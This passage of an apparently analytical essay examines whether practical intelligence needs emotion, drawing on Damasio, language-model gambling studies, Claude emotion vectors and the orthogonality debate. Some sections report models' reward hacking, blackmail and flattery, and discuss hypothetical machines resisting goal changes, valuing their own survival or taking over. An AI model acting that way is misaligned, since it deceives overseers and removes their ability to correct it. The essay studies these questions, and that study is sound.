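The result is persuasive for an agent that has to keep several quantities in balance. Such an agent could instead learn only from whether it survived, but it would probably die before learning much. An agent with nothing to keep in balance does not need this kind of reward. The theory also leaves open what the quantities are, so they could be blood sugar and water, the charge in a battery, or the stock of wire in a paperclip factory. As with the card-playing program, somebody has to supply the ideal levels, and the mathematics works equally well whatever they are.

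### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingston Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that have to keep themselves in working order and can sense how well they are doing. The blog SelfAwarePatterns quotes them as saying that "Today's robots lack feelings" because engineers don't design them to represent their internal state in a way they could experience. Man and Damasio think an artificial equivalent of feeling would motivate a robot to preserve itself and make it more intelligent.

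The proposal is attractive partly because it might help a machine apply what it has learned in one task to another. A robot that has to protect itself has a reason to care about heat, sharp edges and low batteries whatever task it is doing. But SelfAwarePatterns objects that countless species kept themselves alive before one became capable of complex abstract thought. Human intelligence may have started with self-maintenance, but judging by evolution, self-maintenance rarely leads to that kind of intelligence.

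Many machines already regulate themselves in a small way, such as a laptop that slows its processor when it overheats. The laptop doesn't use its temperature to learn about the world or to plan, as Man and Damasio could fairly point out. But a robot could do both without feeling anything, so they would have to show that feeling adds something to the regulation. Whether self-maintenance would limit a machine's final goals is a separate question.

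Man and Damasio later tested part of the idea with Hartmut Neven in *Need Is All You Need* (2022). They trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In an ordinary network, a mistake affects the network only through training. In theirs, the things the network classified could also raise or lower its learning rate, which controls how much it changes after each example. Recognising them correctly helped the network keep itself in good working order.

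The researchers then kept changing which label went with which kind of picture, so the networks had to keep relearning the answers. The self-regulating networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. Making a learner vulnerable to its own mistakes can therefore improve its performance when conditions change.

This result is evidence that vulnerability can be useful, but not that intelligence requires it. A network that has to learn new labels benefits from changing quickly, and a programmer can make any network's learning rate rise when its errors increase, without making the network vulnerable. The ordinary networks could also do the task, though less well when the labels kept changing. Recognising digits is also very different from running a household or a business, which is where Damasio's patients failed.

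## What language models show

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. They can plan a meal, write software or play cards, so they test Damasio's claims better than networks that only recognise digits. They have no heart, gut or skin to send them signals, so if they decide well, some kinds of good decision do not require live feedback from a body. It is harder to tell whether they decide without anything like emotion, because they learned from text written by people who had emotions.

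### Sutskever's patient

In November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling any emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man was articulate and could solve little puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

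Sutskever thought one patient's story might show that evolution built emotions into the human value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come. He did not name the patient or Damasio. The story sounds like that of Damasio's patient Elliot, though Elliot had a tumour and may have kept some emotion.

Sutskever explained that a model could learn sooner if it could estimate how well it was doing partway through a task. Developers often let a model take thousands of steps towards a solution and then grade only the result, so the model learns nothing until the end. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. A programmer who sees after a thousand steps that an approach is hopeless can learn not to try it again, without waiting for a final grade. Sutskever thinks a teenager learning to drive can make this kind of estimate, because she can already sense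 how badly she is driving.

He also suggested that emotions work in so many situations because they are simple. They can still mislead, as hunger does where food is plentiful.

Patel asked whether a model could pick up something similar from its training text. Sutskever said it could, but that this was not obvious. He later conceded that a value function only makes learning more efficient, and that anything you can do with one you can do without it, "just more slowly".

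Slow learning is a bigger problem for animals than for machines, since a program can fail a million times in training. So even if emotions are the human value function, they might be necessary for people but only helpful for a machine.

Sutskever also described a failure that resembles Elliot's. A model does very well on difficult tests, but when someone asks it to fix a bug, it introduces a second one. When the person points that out, it brings back the first. He suspected that companies design training around the tests, and that models are much worse than people at applying what they learn to new situations. He compared the models to a student who practises for 10,000 hours to win programming competitions, and who may have a worse career than one who practised for 100. He did not attribute the failure to a lack of emotion.

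### Five models and four treasure chests

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the Iowa Gambling Task to five language models and to 120 people at two Chinese universities. They turned the decks into treasure chests and changed the payoffs to make it harder for a model to rely on training data about the original game. Each player made 80 choices.

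All five models scored significantly better than the people. The table shows how often each chose the two good decks in the last ten rounds.

| Player | Deck C | Deck D | Both good decks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.3% | 29.4% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 44.3% | 71.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 87.9% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.9% | 56.6% | 96.5% |
| o4-mini | 80.3% | 15.3% | 95.6% |
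| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.9% | 39.3% | 97.3% |

The instructions told both people and models that some chests were worse than others and that they could win by avoiding them, so this hint does not explain why the models did better. Memory may explain much of the difference. Before each choice, a model received a list of all its earlier choices, with every reward and penalty. People saw the result of each round and their running total. Damasio's group had designed the game so that players could not work out exact averages, but a player with the full list could.

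Li and colleagues also fitted a formula to the choices. In this formula, the value a player gives to the chest just opened changes as follows:

new value = A × old value + u

Here u is how good or bad the latest result seemed to the player, and A is the proportion of the old value that is kept each round. The average A was 0.706 for people and 0.978 for DeepSeek-R1. After ten rounds, the effect of a penalty would shrink to about 3 per cent of its original size (0.706¹⁰) for a typical person, but only to about 80 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The formula therefore implies that the models weighted recent and past results more evenly than people did, although Li and colleagues write the opposite.

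A deck with rare, large penalties is dangerous to anyone who forgets them. These figures suggest that the models retained information about the penalties for longer and did not need a gut feeling to do so.

The formula also multiplies every loss by a number for loss aversion, which was higher for four of the models than for people. This number only summarises how strongly past losses influenced later choices, so it does not measure fear. A programmer could add the same number to the simple card-playing program described earlier.

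### Betting almost everything

Li and colleagues also used a game in which the odds are known. A coin is in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player picks a colour and bets between 5 and 95 per cent of her points on it. If six boxes are red, betting 95 of 100 points on red gives an average gain of:

(0.6 × 95) − (0.4 × 95) = 19 points

A bet of 25 points gains 5 on average, and larger bets gain more, so a player who cares only about the average should always bet the maximum. But she then has a 40 per cent chance of being left with 5 points.

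People bet cautiously when the odds were nearly even and raised their bets as the odds improved. The models varied their bets much less. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet around 90 per cent whatever the odds and scored highest. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet less than 30 per cent and scored worse than people.

Li and colleagues point out that doctors treat a failure to adjust bets to the odds as a sign of trouble in people, and that it is common in addiction and depression. It helps in this game because the points reset to 100 every eight rounds, so losses have no lasting effect. Someone who invested his savings this way would soon lose them, as Elliot did. The models' high scores therefore show that they can pursue a stated target, but not that they would choose a sensible target for a person's life.

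The models also did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where four outscored the human participants and DeepSeek-R1 matched them. Elliot passed that test too, so a good score is weak evidence of the ability he lacked.

### Newer models

All five of these models are old, and there is less evidence on their successors. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compared people with successive OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, in a gambling task that also asked players to rate their happiness. Newer models took more risks. They became more like people in some ways, such as how the prospect of winning or losing influenced their choices, but they came to weigh losses less than equal gains, the reverse of loss aversion.

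This is the opposite of what Li and colleagues found for most of their models. The games and the models differed, so the two results may both be right. But together they make it unlikely that human writing gave all language models the same settled attitude to losing.

The OpenAI models' happiness ratings were also higher than people's throughout, and the effect of past results on the ratings faded faster. Companies train models to sound pleasant, which could explain the high ratings even if the models were not in a good mood.

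Wizwand, a site that compiles benchmark results, lists scores for more recent models on the card game itself in *Human Process Distribution Matching on Iowa Gambling Task (IGT)* (2026). The scores measure how many standard deviations a model's way of playing is from people's. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.56 away on average, GPT-5 1.91 and a Claude Sonnet model 3.32. These scores suggest that newer models have not all come to play as people do, though they don't measure who won more money.

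Models can also gamble badly. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) found that models' tendency toward the betting patterns doctors call pathological gambling depends on how much freedom they have over their decisions. A model that plays well under one set of rules may therefore play recklessly under another. In two models whose internal workings are public, the researchers could predict risky betting from the model's internal activity at the moment of decision, and could change the size of the bet by altering that activity.

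### Making a model angry

If emotion guides a model's choices, changing the emotion should change how it plays the card game. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* with four small models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Without naming the emotion, they asked each model to imagine a scene that would cause happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety. The scene stayed in the conversation while the model played 100 rounds.

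The study was based on a 2008 experiment with people, in which happy players improved sharply early in the game and sad players improved more gradually. In the language models, no emotion had a stable average effect, and the models learned to prefer the good decks in a neutral condition too.

An angry scene in the conversation affected play in some cases. The 20-billion-parameter model recovered less well from early choices of bad decks. With the same simple set-up, one of the smaller models settled on a deck about 11 rounds earlier, but the largest model settled later. Ho and colleagues tried several models, three ways of organising the model's memory and reasoning, and several measures of play, so a few significant results could have arisen by chance. The early changes also did not reliably lead to worse decisions later.

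A null result is informative only if the models were in some sense angry as they played. To check this, the researchers asked each model to rate the emotion in the scene it had written. The ratings show that the models could recognise anger in a text, but not that anything like anger lasted for 100 rounds of cards.

In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) found directions in the models' internal activity that corresponded to six emotions. They then pushed the activity along one of these directions, a technique called steering, while the model made a strategic choice, such as whether to cooperate with a partner or betray him. Steering changed the models' choices, but often erratically, and sometimes the change was the opposite of the one expected in people.

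The researchers also checked whether steering changed which emotion a model reported, by steering one layer at a time and asking the model to pick a label for its state. Even at very high strengths, steering towards fear made "fear" the most likely answer at no more than 7 of 88 layers, while steering towards happiness did the same for "happiness" at up to 29. The main experiments steered many layers together, so this check may understate the effect. Still, a vector that researchers label "fear" may not affect a model the way fear affects a person.

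### 171 emotion vectors

The most detailed work on this comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model than those in the steering experiments above. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, all about characters who felt that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them an *emotion vector* for each emotion, a direction in the model's activity that experimenters can strengthen or weaken.

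The emotion vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. The researchers gave the model a message about taking Tylenol for back pain and changed only the dose. The vectors responded differently as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

Next, the team tested whether the vectors influence preferences. They listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They used the answers to give each activity an Elo score, a kind of rating used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher, while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower.

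To test whether the vectors influence the model's preferences or only reflect them, the researchers steered the model on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half alone. Strengthening the "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a model that was equally likely to choose either of two activities would then choose the steered one about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and about 15 per cent with "hostile".

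This result is much better evidence than a model's remarks about its feelings, because the experimenters changed the signal and the model's choices changed as a result. Strengthening "blissful" also did part of what pleasant feelings do in Williams's account of functional affect. But the steering may have changed what the model took the activity to be. Adding "hostile" to "format data into tables" might make the task seem like something done in a hostile way, and the model could then reject it without anything like displeasure. The model also only stated its preferences and did not have to carry out the activities.

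Sofroniew and colleagues report that the vectors also influence behavior, including blackmail, flattery and *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score by a trick instead of doing the task. They call the phenomenon "functional emotions" and say it does not imply that the model feels anything.

They found no lasting activity that corresponds to a mood. The vectors follow whatever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whether it belongs to the assistant, the user or a character in a story. The model can still take account of an earlier emotion because it has access to earlier parts of the conversation. If smaller models work the same way, the lack of lasting activity may explain why an angry scene at the start of a card game had so little effect by the fiftieth card.

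Steering shows that an emotion-like signal can change a model's choice, but only removing such signals could show whether good choices depend on them. None of these experiments is equivalent to Damasio's studies of patients. To get closer, researchers would have to suppress all the emotion vectors in a capable model, check that it still passed tests of knowledge and reasoning, and then see whether it made bad decisions over a long task.

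### An echo of a bad experience

In a small study, *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) tried to build a somatic marker in a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. He started from Anthropic's finding that strengthening a "desperation" signal increased reward hacking 14-fold. He recorded the emotional part of the model's activity as it processed a description of an experience, then added it back as an "echo" when the model later faced a similar situation.

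The decision was much simpler than the Iowa Gambling Task, although Glover calls it that. The model chose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had suffered injuries and delays, and a red path, where they had travelled safely. It made the choice 40 times in each condition. With neither a description of those journeys nor an echo, it chose red 20 per cent of the time, because it had a strong bias towards blue and towards whichever path came first. With the echo alone, the figure was 22 per cent, which is no real difference. It rose to 52 per cent with the description alone and 80 per cent with both.

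Glover compares the model that had only the description to a patient with vmPFC damage, who knows which option is bad but doesn't act on that knowledge. But the results look different when we separate them by the order of the paths. The last column follows from the other two.

| What the model received | All choices | Blue path first | Red path first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 0% | 40% |
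| Description only | 52% | 10% | 95% |
| Description and echo | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The description alone was enough when the red path came first, so the echo helped only when the better path was second. The echo may have made the description more influential, as Glover thinks, or it may have weakened the model's habit of picking the first option. Testing an equally strong signal with no emotional content would help to distinguish these explanations.

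Glover also chose the echo's strength after trying a range of strengths on this same decision, which tends to make a result look better than it is. At that strength, about half of the model's responses turned into unrelated stories. The study shows that the experiment is possible, but the experiment needs repeating on larger models. The models in Li's study had only a written record of past results, the equivalent of Glover's description, and most chose well.

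### Whose emotions?

A critic of Damasio can point out that these models have never had a racing heart or a tight stomach, yet they play his group's game better than people do. Their success is good evidence against any theory that weighing uncertain gains and losses requires a living body.

Someone who thinks practical intelligence requires emotion can reply that language models depend on other people's emotions. Human writing is full of warnings, regrets and advice from people who learned by being hurt. Sofroniew and colleagues explain that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents frustration will predict the next sentence better. Just as Elliot's social knowledge may have come from his earlier emotional life, a language model's may come from the emotional lives of millions of writers.

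The reply is plausible, but it supports only a claim about where the knowledge came from. Even if people needed emotion to learn that a smooth-talking partner may be a cheat, a machine might use that lesson without having emotions. The defender would also have to explain how programs such as AlphaZero, which never saw human writing, can learn from wins and losses alone to choose well, although they do so only in narrow games.

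### Prediction and reward

Companies train language models in two main stages, which are easy to confuse when asking whether a model has drives. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. In later training, it produces answers or actions, and developers adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely.

A language model learns about drives by predicting text. A model that can continue a miser's diary must in some way represent his greed, and it can continue a saint's diary equally well. But representing a drive is different from having one. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that models also represent hunger and fatigue, and nobody supposes that these representations make a model look for food. A model that has only been pretrained may write as if it were pursuing a goal, but the goal changes with the text.

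Reward training comes closer to supplying a drive, because it favours whatever gets a task done. A model that gives up at the first error earns a low score, so training makes it more likely to try again. This gives the model a lasting tendency to keep going, but a drive also starts behaviour. An ordinary chatbot waits for a prompt, like the patients with auto-activation deficit, and Li and colleagues prompted the models before every choice in the card game. However, a programmer can easily automate the prompts by running the model in a loop.

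The reward score is usually not used after training. A trained model may therefore keep the habits that earned reward but not pursue reward as a goal, just as people enjoy sweet food without trying to spread their genes. Reward hacking shows that these habits can be directed at something other than what the developers wanted.

Reward training may make models bet more heavily. The two models that bet most heavily in the betting game, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which developers train intensively with rewards for correct solutions. But the other three had some reward training too, and the models differ in many other ways. Testing the same model on the same games before and after its reward training would be more informative.

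### Long tasks

Card games last a few minutes, but Damasio's patients failed over months. The best evidence on longer work comes from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. It rates each task by the time a skilled person would need, and finds the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put that length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

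An agent that completes a sixteen-hour task, equal to two working days, has to keep a goal in view, drop approaches that fail and notice when it has finished. It does this without hunger or any need to earn a living. Elliot, by contrast, could spend a whole day on one of a client's papers. But the agent fails half the tasks of that length, and the tasks are mostly computing problems, chosen by people, with a clear test of success. Elliot also did well when other people set the question, and his troubles began when he had to decide for himself what mattered.

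### A capable AI without goals

If reward training gives a model something like drives, developers could try to build AI without reward training. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his colleagues proposed such a design, called "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving the probability that each answer is true. The system would be designed to understand the world without having goals in it. People could use it for research, or to estimate the risk that another AI's planned action would cause harm and block the action if that risk was too high.

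The Scientist AI proposal assumes that intelligence, in the sense of understanding, can be separated from motivation. It is compatible with the claim that practical intelligence needs valuation, because the people using the system, not the system itself, would supply the goals and choose and carry out the actions.

One objection is that users would undo the separation. Someone could ask which action would most probably make him rich, carry it out, and ask again. A short program could automate these steps, and the combined system would then be an agent with a goal. Bengio's design can't prevent this by itself, so it would need rules about who may use it and how. Companies would also have a strong reason to build the agent, since customers pay for finished work as well as for good answers.

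A system probably also has to rank some things to understand the world well. A scientist has to decide which theory to examine next and which experiment is worth running. A machine with limited computing time faces the same kind of choice, so it needs some measure of which calculation would be most useful. This is valuation, though it ranks only ways of finding things out. Bengio could accept this and still deny that the system has goals in the outside world. However, a system rewarded for accurate answers might learn to make the world easier to predict, for example by making self-fulfilling forecasts. To avoid this, developers would have to train it to judge what is true without rewarding it for the effects of its answers.

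## Whether a need for motivation limits final goals

An agent may need a motivational system without needing any particular goal, just as a letter needs an address but not any particular address. Bostrom can therefore accept that every capable agent needs motivation. He himself says that an agent may not count as having a set of motivations unless they are connected to how it makes decisions.

The same reply works if the motivational system has to be emotional. Pessoa, in *Robot Cognition Requires Thinking and Feeling*, doubts that true intelligence can exist without emotion, which helps determine the personal significance of objects and actions. A machine thrilled by paperclips and bored by everything else would meet this condition. Anyone who claims that the goals of capable machines are limited has to show that certain goals could not motivate a capable agent, or that certain goals must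 motivate one.

### What Bostrom takes from Hume

Bostrom uses Hume's theory to answer the objection that intelligence would bring certain goals with it. A very intelligent machine would learn many facts, perhaps including moral facts, and the objection assumes that believing them would be enough to motivate it. *Superintelligence 9*, a discussion of Bostrom's later book, calls this the "motivating belief objection". It fails if Hume was right that belief alone does not motivate action.

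Because Hume may have been wrong, Bostrom suggests three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could still be true:

- **Stronger desires.** A machine might have desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do.
- **Missing beliefs.** A machine might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- **An alien design.** A machine might have nothing that clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires, but still pursue whatever goal its designers gave it.

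The second suggestion is less odd than it first seems. A machine that predicted people well would know what they call wrong, but it could know this without grasping any moral facts, just as an atheist can know what a religion forbids. Some critics of the third suggestion object that nobody can reason about means and ends without some sort of desire. Bostrom does not need to deny this, because his imagined machine is still motivated, though its motivation need not resemble a person's.

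*The domain of orthogonality* disagrees with Bostrom, arguing that much of the range of possible agents would disappear if moral truths motivated whoever knew them. Bostrom's answer depends on the difference between intelligence and rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. A machine might likewise lack whatever faculty makes moral facts motivating and still be very good at achieving its goals.

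As with Nagel's view, any limit that moral knowledge placed on a machine's goals would come from reason and not from emotion.

### What someone who denies the thesis must claim

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), admits that the thesis is false if taken literally and defends a narrower version. Like Bostrom, he makes an exception for agents that want to be less intelligent. He adds that an agent could not function if it took twenty years to check what its goal was. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complicated to use, and claims that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any other goal.

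His first argument is that a designer can turn any measurable goal into a reward, and that some learning methods work with whatever reward they receive. He cites AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that is about as good as possible at maximising any reward. No computer could run AIXI, and the versions that could run in principle would need enormous resources. The argument therefore shows that the goals are possible in theory, but not that anyone could build the agents.

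Armstrong then argues that if some goal were impossible for any efficient agent, it would also be impossible for a whole society, which he counts as an agent if it acts like one. Even a rich society that badly wanted to achieve the goal, perhaps because someone had threatened to destroy the society otherwise, would have to fail. He thinks this contradicts everything we know about people.

People in such a society would make paperclips in order to survive, and few would care about paperclips for their own sake. Armstrong can still count paperclips as the society's goal, because he says an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. But a defender of line 4 could object that the individuals' final goals have not changed. The example shows that ordinary human motives can serve almost any end, which is enough for someone worried about what a machine would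 do. It doesn't show that an agent could pursue almost anything for its own sake, which is the stricter sense of having a final goal.

Armstrong's argument about "oracles" avoids this problem. An oracle, in his sense, is a machine that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would happen if a government adopted a certain policy. Anyone who had one could connect it to a less intelligent agent with any goal, which is what critics of Bengio's Scientist AI worry about. Armstrong treats this combination as evidence for the thesis because its intelligence and motivation are in separate parts. Mitchell, who doubts that intelligence can be separated from desires, would have to say that nobody can build an oracle. Language models make that harder to believe than in 2013, although they still make too many mistakes to count as oracles.

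### A machine that wants nothing

Edge's *Caring Machines* makes a bold argument that emotion limits what machines could want. It takes Elliot's case to show that nobody can decide anything without emotion. Deciding requires wanting one outcome more than another, and wanting, according to the essay, is fundamentally emotional. No formula tells people whether an apple is better than an orange, but they can easily choose because they feel that they want one more.

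The essay compares a machine without feelings to a severely depressed person who cannot feel pleasure. Such a person may stay in bed for days because they don't expect to enjoy anything. The essay argues that an unfeeling machine would be "forever bedbound", so it would never rebel against people, however well it could think. It also says that anyone is unlikely to give a machine subjective feelings soon, because neuroscientists are far from understanding how the brain produces them.

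Elliot is a poor example of this. The essay describes him as unable to make decisions or take action, but he kept starting businesses. Patients with auto-activation deficit are more like the bedbound machine, but they have often lost feeling as well as drive.

The essay also treats wanting, which it describes as a "visceral pang", as the same thing as the brain activity that compares options and produces a choice. A machine could compare options without feeling that pang. The AI agents that METR tested already work towards results over long tasks, and nobody had to give them a feeling of wanting first.

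These agents may not *really* want anything, as a defender of the essay could reply, but a machine can do harm without wanting to. Armstrong remarks that nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to refuse to detonate because people will die. A more capable weapon that could choose routes and avoid defences would be more dangerous, even if it felt no more than the missile does.

If the essay were right that no unfeeling machine could act, such machines could have no goals, kind or cruel. That would still leave open which goals a feeling machine could have, and the essay suggests that these could vary a lot. It says that dolphins and sharks can both feel, but only dolphins can feel for others. It urges anyone who builds feeling machines to make them like dolphins, which would be unnecessary if feeling guaranteed good goals.

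### When survival becomes an end in itself

Man and Damasio's proposal for robots that have to keep themselves in working order suggests a more limited argument. They claim only that such a robot would be more intelligent, but someone could go further and claim that no machine can become broadly competent unless it cares about its own condition. If that were true, every broadly competent machine would share at least one final goal with animals.

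Bostrom would again reply that a machine might look after itself only in order to finish its task. He adds that software can often copy itself or move to another computer, so it might have little reason to preserve any particular copy or computer.

A robot that makes paperclips can illustrate how the two kinds of caring differ. It earns one point for each paperclip and *k* points for each day it stays in working order. It has enough wire left for 500 paperclips, but making them will wear out its motor for good. If it doesn't make them, it will sit idle in working order for 100 days, and then its owners will scrap it.

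| Value of a day in working order (*k*) | Points for making the last paperclips | Points for staying idle | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | Makes them |
| 1 | 500 | 100 | Makes them |
| 10 | 500 | 1,000 | Stays idle |

A robot with *k* = 0 would still have looked after its motor while it had plenty of wire, because it needed the motor. Only the robots with a higher *k* treat their own condition as an end in itself.

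If competence required such an end, the orthogonality thesis would need a correction, because no competent robot could have *k* = 0. The correction would be small if a low value of *k* were enough, since the robot with *k* = 1 cares about itself and still wears itself out making paperclips. To establish a serious limit on final goals, a defender of this argument would have to show that competence requires self-concern strong enough to compete with everything else the machine wants.

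Even very strong self-concern might not restrict what a machine does. Armstrong imagines a program with two parts, one whose only goal is to survive, and another, which can be very simple, that checks whether some other goal is being met and erases the first part if it isn't. The program as a whole will pursue whatever goal the second part can measure, just as a person with a gun to his head will do almost anything. So even if every capable machine needed a survival drive, that drive might not protect anyone from the paperclip-maker.

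Engineers would find it hard to tell during training whether a robot was learning to protect itself as an end or as a means of making paperclips. A broken robot makes no paperclips, so the two kinds of robot would normally behave alike until something forced them to choose between protecting themselves and making paperclips. Engineers could include such choices in the training. But they could also lead a robot to value its own maintenance as an end, by rewarding it directly for maintenance in order to speed up its learning. Singh and colleagues' simulated agents learned best from similar rewards, for things that their designer did not ultimately care about.

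Whether a rewarded habit lasts may depend on when the machine learns it. A simple learner that can't foresee the consequences of a flat battery can learn only that charging is good. If it later becomes able to plan, it could work out why charging was useful and start to treat it as a means. It could also keep valuing charging for its own sake, as people still enjoy sugar after learning why their ancestors needed it. Armstrong expects a humanlike agent to soon adopt goals it first pursued under threat, and he compares it to hostages who come to sympathise with their captors. This is weak evidence about machines, but if he is right, a machine that began by caring only about survival could acquire many other final goals.

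Bostrom argues that a final goal, once acquired, might be hard to remove, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, and so has a reason to stop anyone from changing them. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. But if a machine already valued its own survival by the time it understood its training, it might resist engineers who tried to remove that value.

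Competence might also require feeling, and a machine with feelings could come to seek pleasant ones for their own sake. This would limit its goals only if pleasure had to come from particular things. People get pleasure from many things, including collecting stamps and running marathons. Sofroniew and colleagues' results with the "blissful" vector similarly suggest that one emotion-like signal can promote many different ends.

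### Drives needed for learning

A third argument concerns how a machine becomes intelligent. A child learns by exploring, imitating and trying to please people. Perhaps nothing can develop general intelligence without drives to do such things, and perhaps those drives permanently affect what the learner wants.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that machines may need some drives to learn. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) divides the brain into two systems. The larger one, which includes the cortex, learns almost everything during a person's life. The smaller one, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies inborn drives that steer the learning. Engineers who copied the learning system would have to choose which drives to include with it. Byrnes thinks that some, such as curiosity, may be necessary for the machine to become intelligent. Engineers could leave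 out others, including the social instincts behind human kindness, and could add drives that no animal has, such as a desire to increase a company's bank balance.

Byrnes therefore accepts that intelligence may need certain drives, but still thinks that machines could have goals very unlike ours. His view depends on the drives needed for learning being few and compatible with many other goals. Curiosity probably is compatible with them, since a machine whose goal is to make paperclips could also be curious and spend some of its time investigating wire.

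Others expect a machine's upbringing to limit its goals much more. They think an AI that grows up among people will acquire values roughly like theirs, even if other values are possible in principle. Heylighen says something similar about language models. But the texts these models learn from describe very different values, those of misers as well as saints. Developers then train the models further to favour some of this behaviour over the rest, and other developers could favour something else.

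Even if every practical way of training a capable machine left it with some human values, machines with other goals could still be possible. Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible in principle, so this limit on training would not refute it, though the thesis would be less useful for predicting what machines engineers were likely to build.

Armstrong separates two claims. *Incompleteness* says that no superintelligence designed by people could have goals from certain large categories. *Convergence*, a much stronger claim, says that all such machines would end up with one of a few goals. He finds convergence very unlikely, because it would have to happen even if the designers knew about it and did everything they could to prevent it. He quotes a commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. He concedes that incompleteness is more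 plausible, and that some possible goals may be out of reach.

The need for certain drives in learning could support incompleteness, but it gives little support to convergence. Even if every machine had to be curious, curious machines could differ in almost every other respect. Incompleteness is not necessarily reassuring, because the goals that training can't reach might include the ones people most want a machine to have.

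Engineers might also avoid the limit by letting a machine learn with whatever drives it needs and changing its goals afterwards. Armstrong imagines starting with the mind of a charity worker obsessed with saving the lives of strangers, and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". He admits that this is speculative. The method would fail if the machine's knowledge and its original values were too closely connected to separate, as Mitchell suspects they are in people. Researchers could test this by giving an existing trained model several very different goals and measuring how much ability it lost each time.

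### Could a capable machine change its mind?

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who fear a machine like the paperclip-maker use "intelligence" in two senses. *Instrumental* intelligence is the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. *General* intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who may realise that the army should lose a battle to win the war.

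Müller and Cannon accept Bostrom's thesis that instrumental intelligence can go with any goal, but they doubt that a machine with only instrumental intelligence would take over the world. In a story they discuss, a chess computer realises that it could win more games if it had more electricity, and eventually that it should kill everyone who might interfere. To reach these conclusions, it has to consider much more than chess. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think "I cannot win if I am turned off" could not also think "Some things are more important than winning". People do think this, and sometimes change their goals as a result.

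One answer is that a machine could have the second thought without changing its goal. It might know that most people consider their children more important than chess, and use this fact to distract an opponent. The machine would need broad knowledge to look beyond the chessboard for ways to win, but the goal of winning is enough to determine which knowledge is useful.

A machine that did assess its own goal would also need a standard to judge it by. If its only standard was how many games it won, it would conclude that winning was an excellent goal. Müller and Cannon reply that defenders of this position assume no goal is better than any other, and should say so and justify it. But the position doesn't require that assumption, because a machine might not care even if some goals really are better than others. Müller and Cannon discuss this possibility too, and question whether anyone could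 have moral insight without moral motivation. The debate between Roskies and her critics about patients with vmPFC damage is partly about whether real people can have that insight without the motivation.

Müller and Cannon are more persuasive about machines with several goals. Someone who wants both to win at chess and to be a good parent can use one goal to criticise the other, and may give up chess. A machine with a complicated mixture of goals might revise them in ways its designers didn't expect. Emotion may matter here, because people often rethink their goals when success disappoints them or when they feel ashamed. If so, a machine with humanlike emotions might be more likely to change its goals than one without them. That would make its goals harder to predict, but it would not show that any particular goal was impossible.

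### Different moral choices, similar IQ

Research on humans offers some evidence on whether emotions can change while intellect stays much the same, and whether people's ends change with their emotions. Koenigs and colleagues presented 50 imaginary situations to six patients with vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 12 healthy people. Each situation ended with a question about whether the participant would take a certain action to bring about a certain result.

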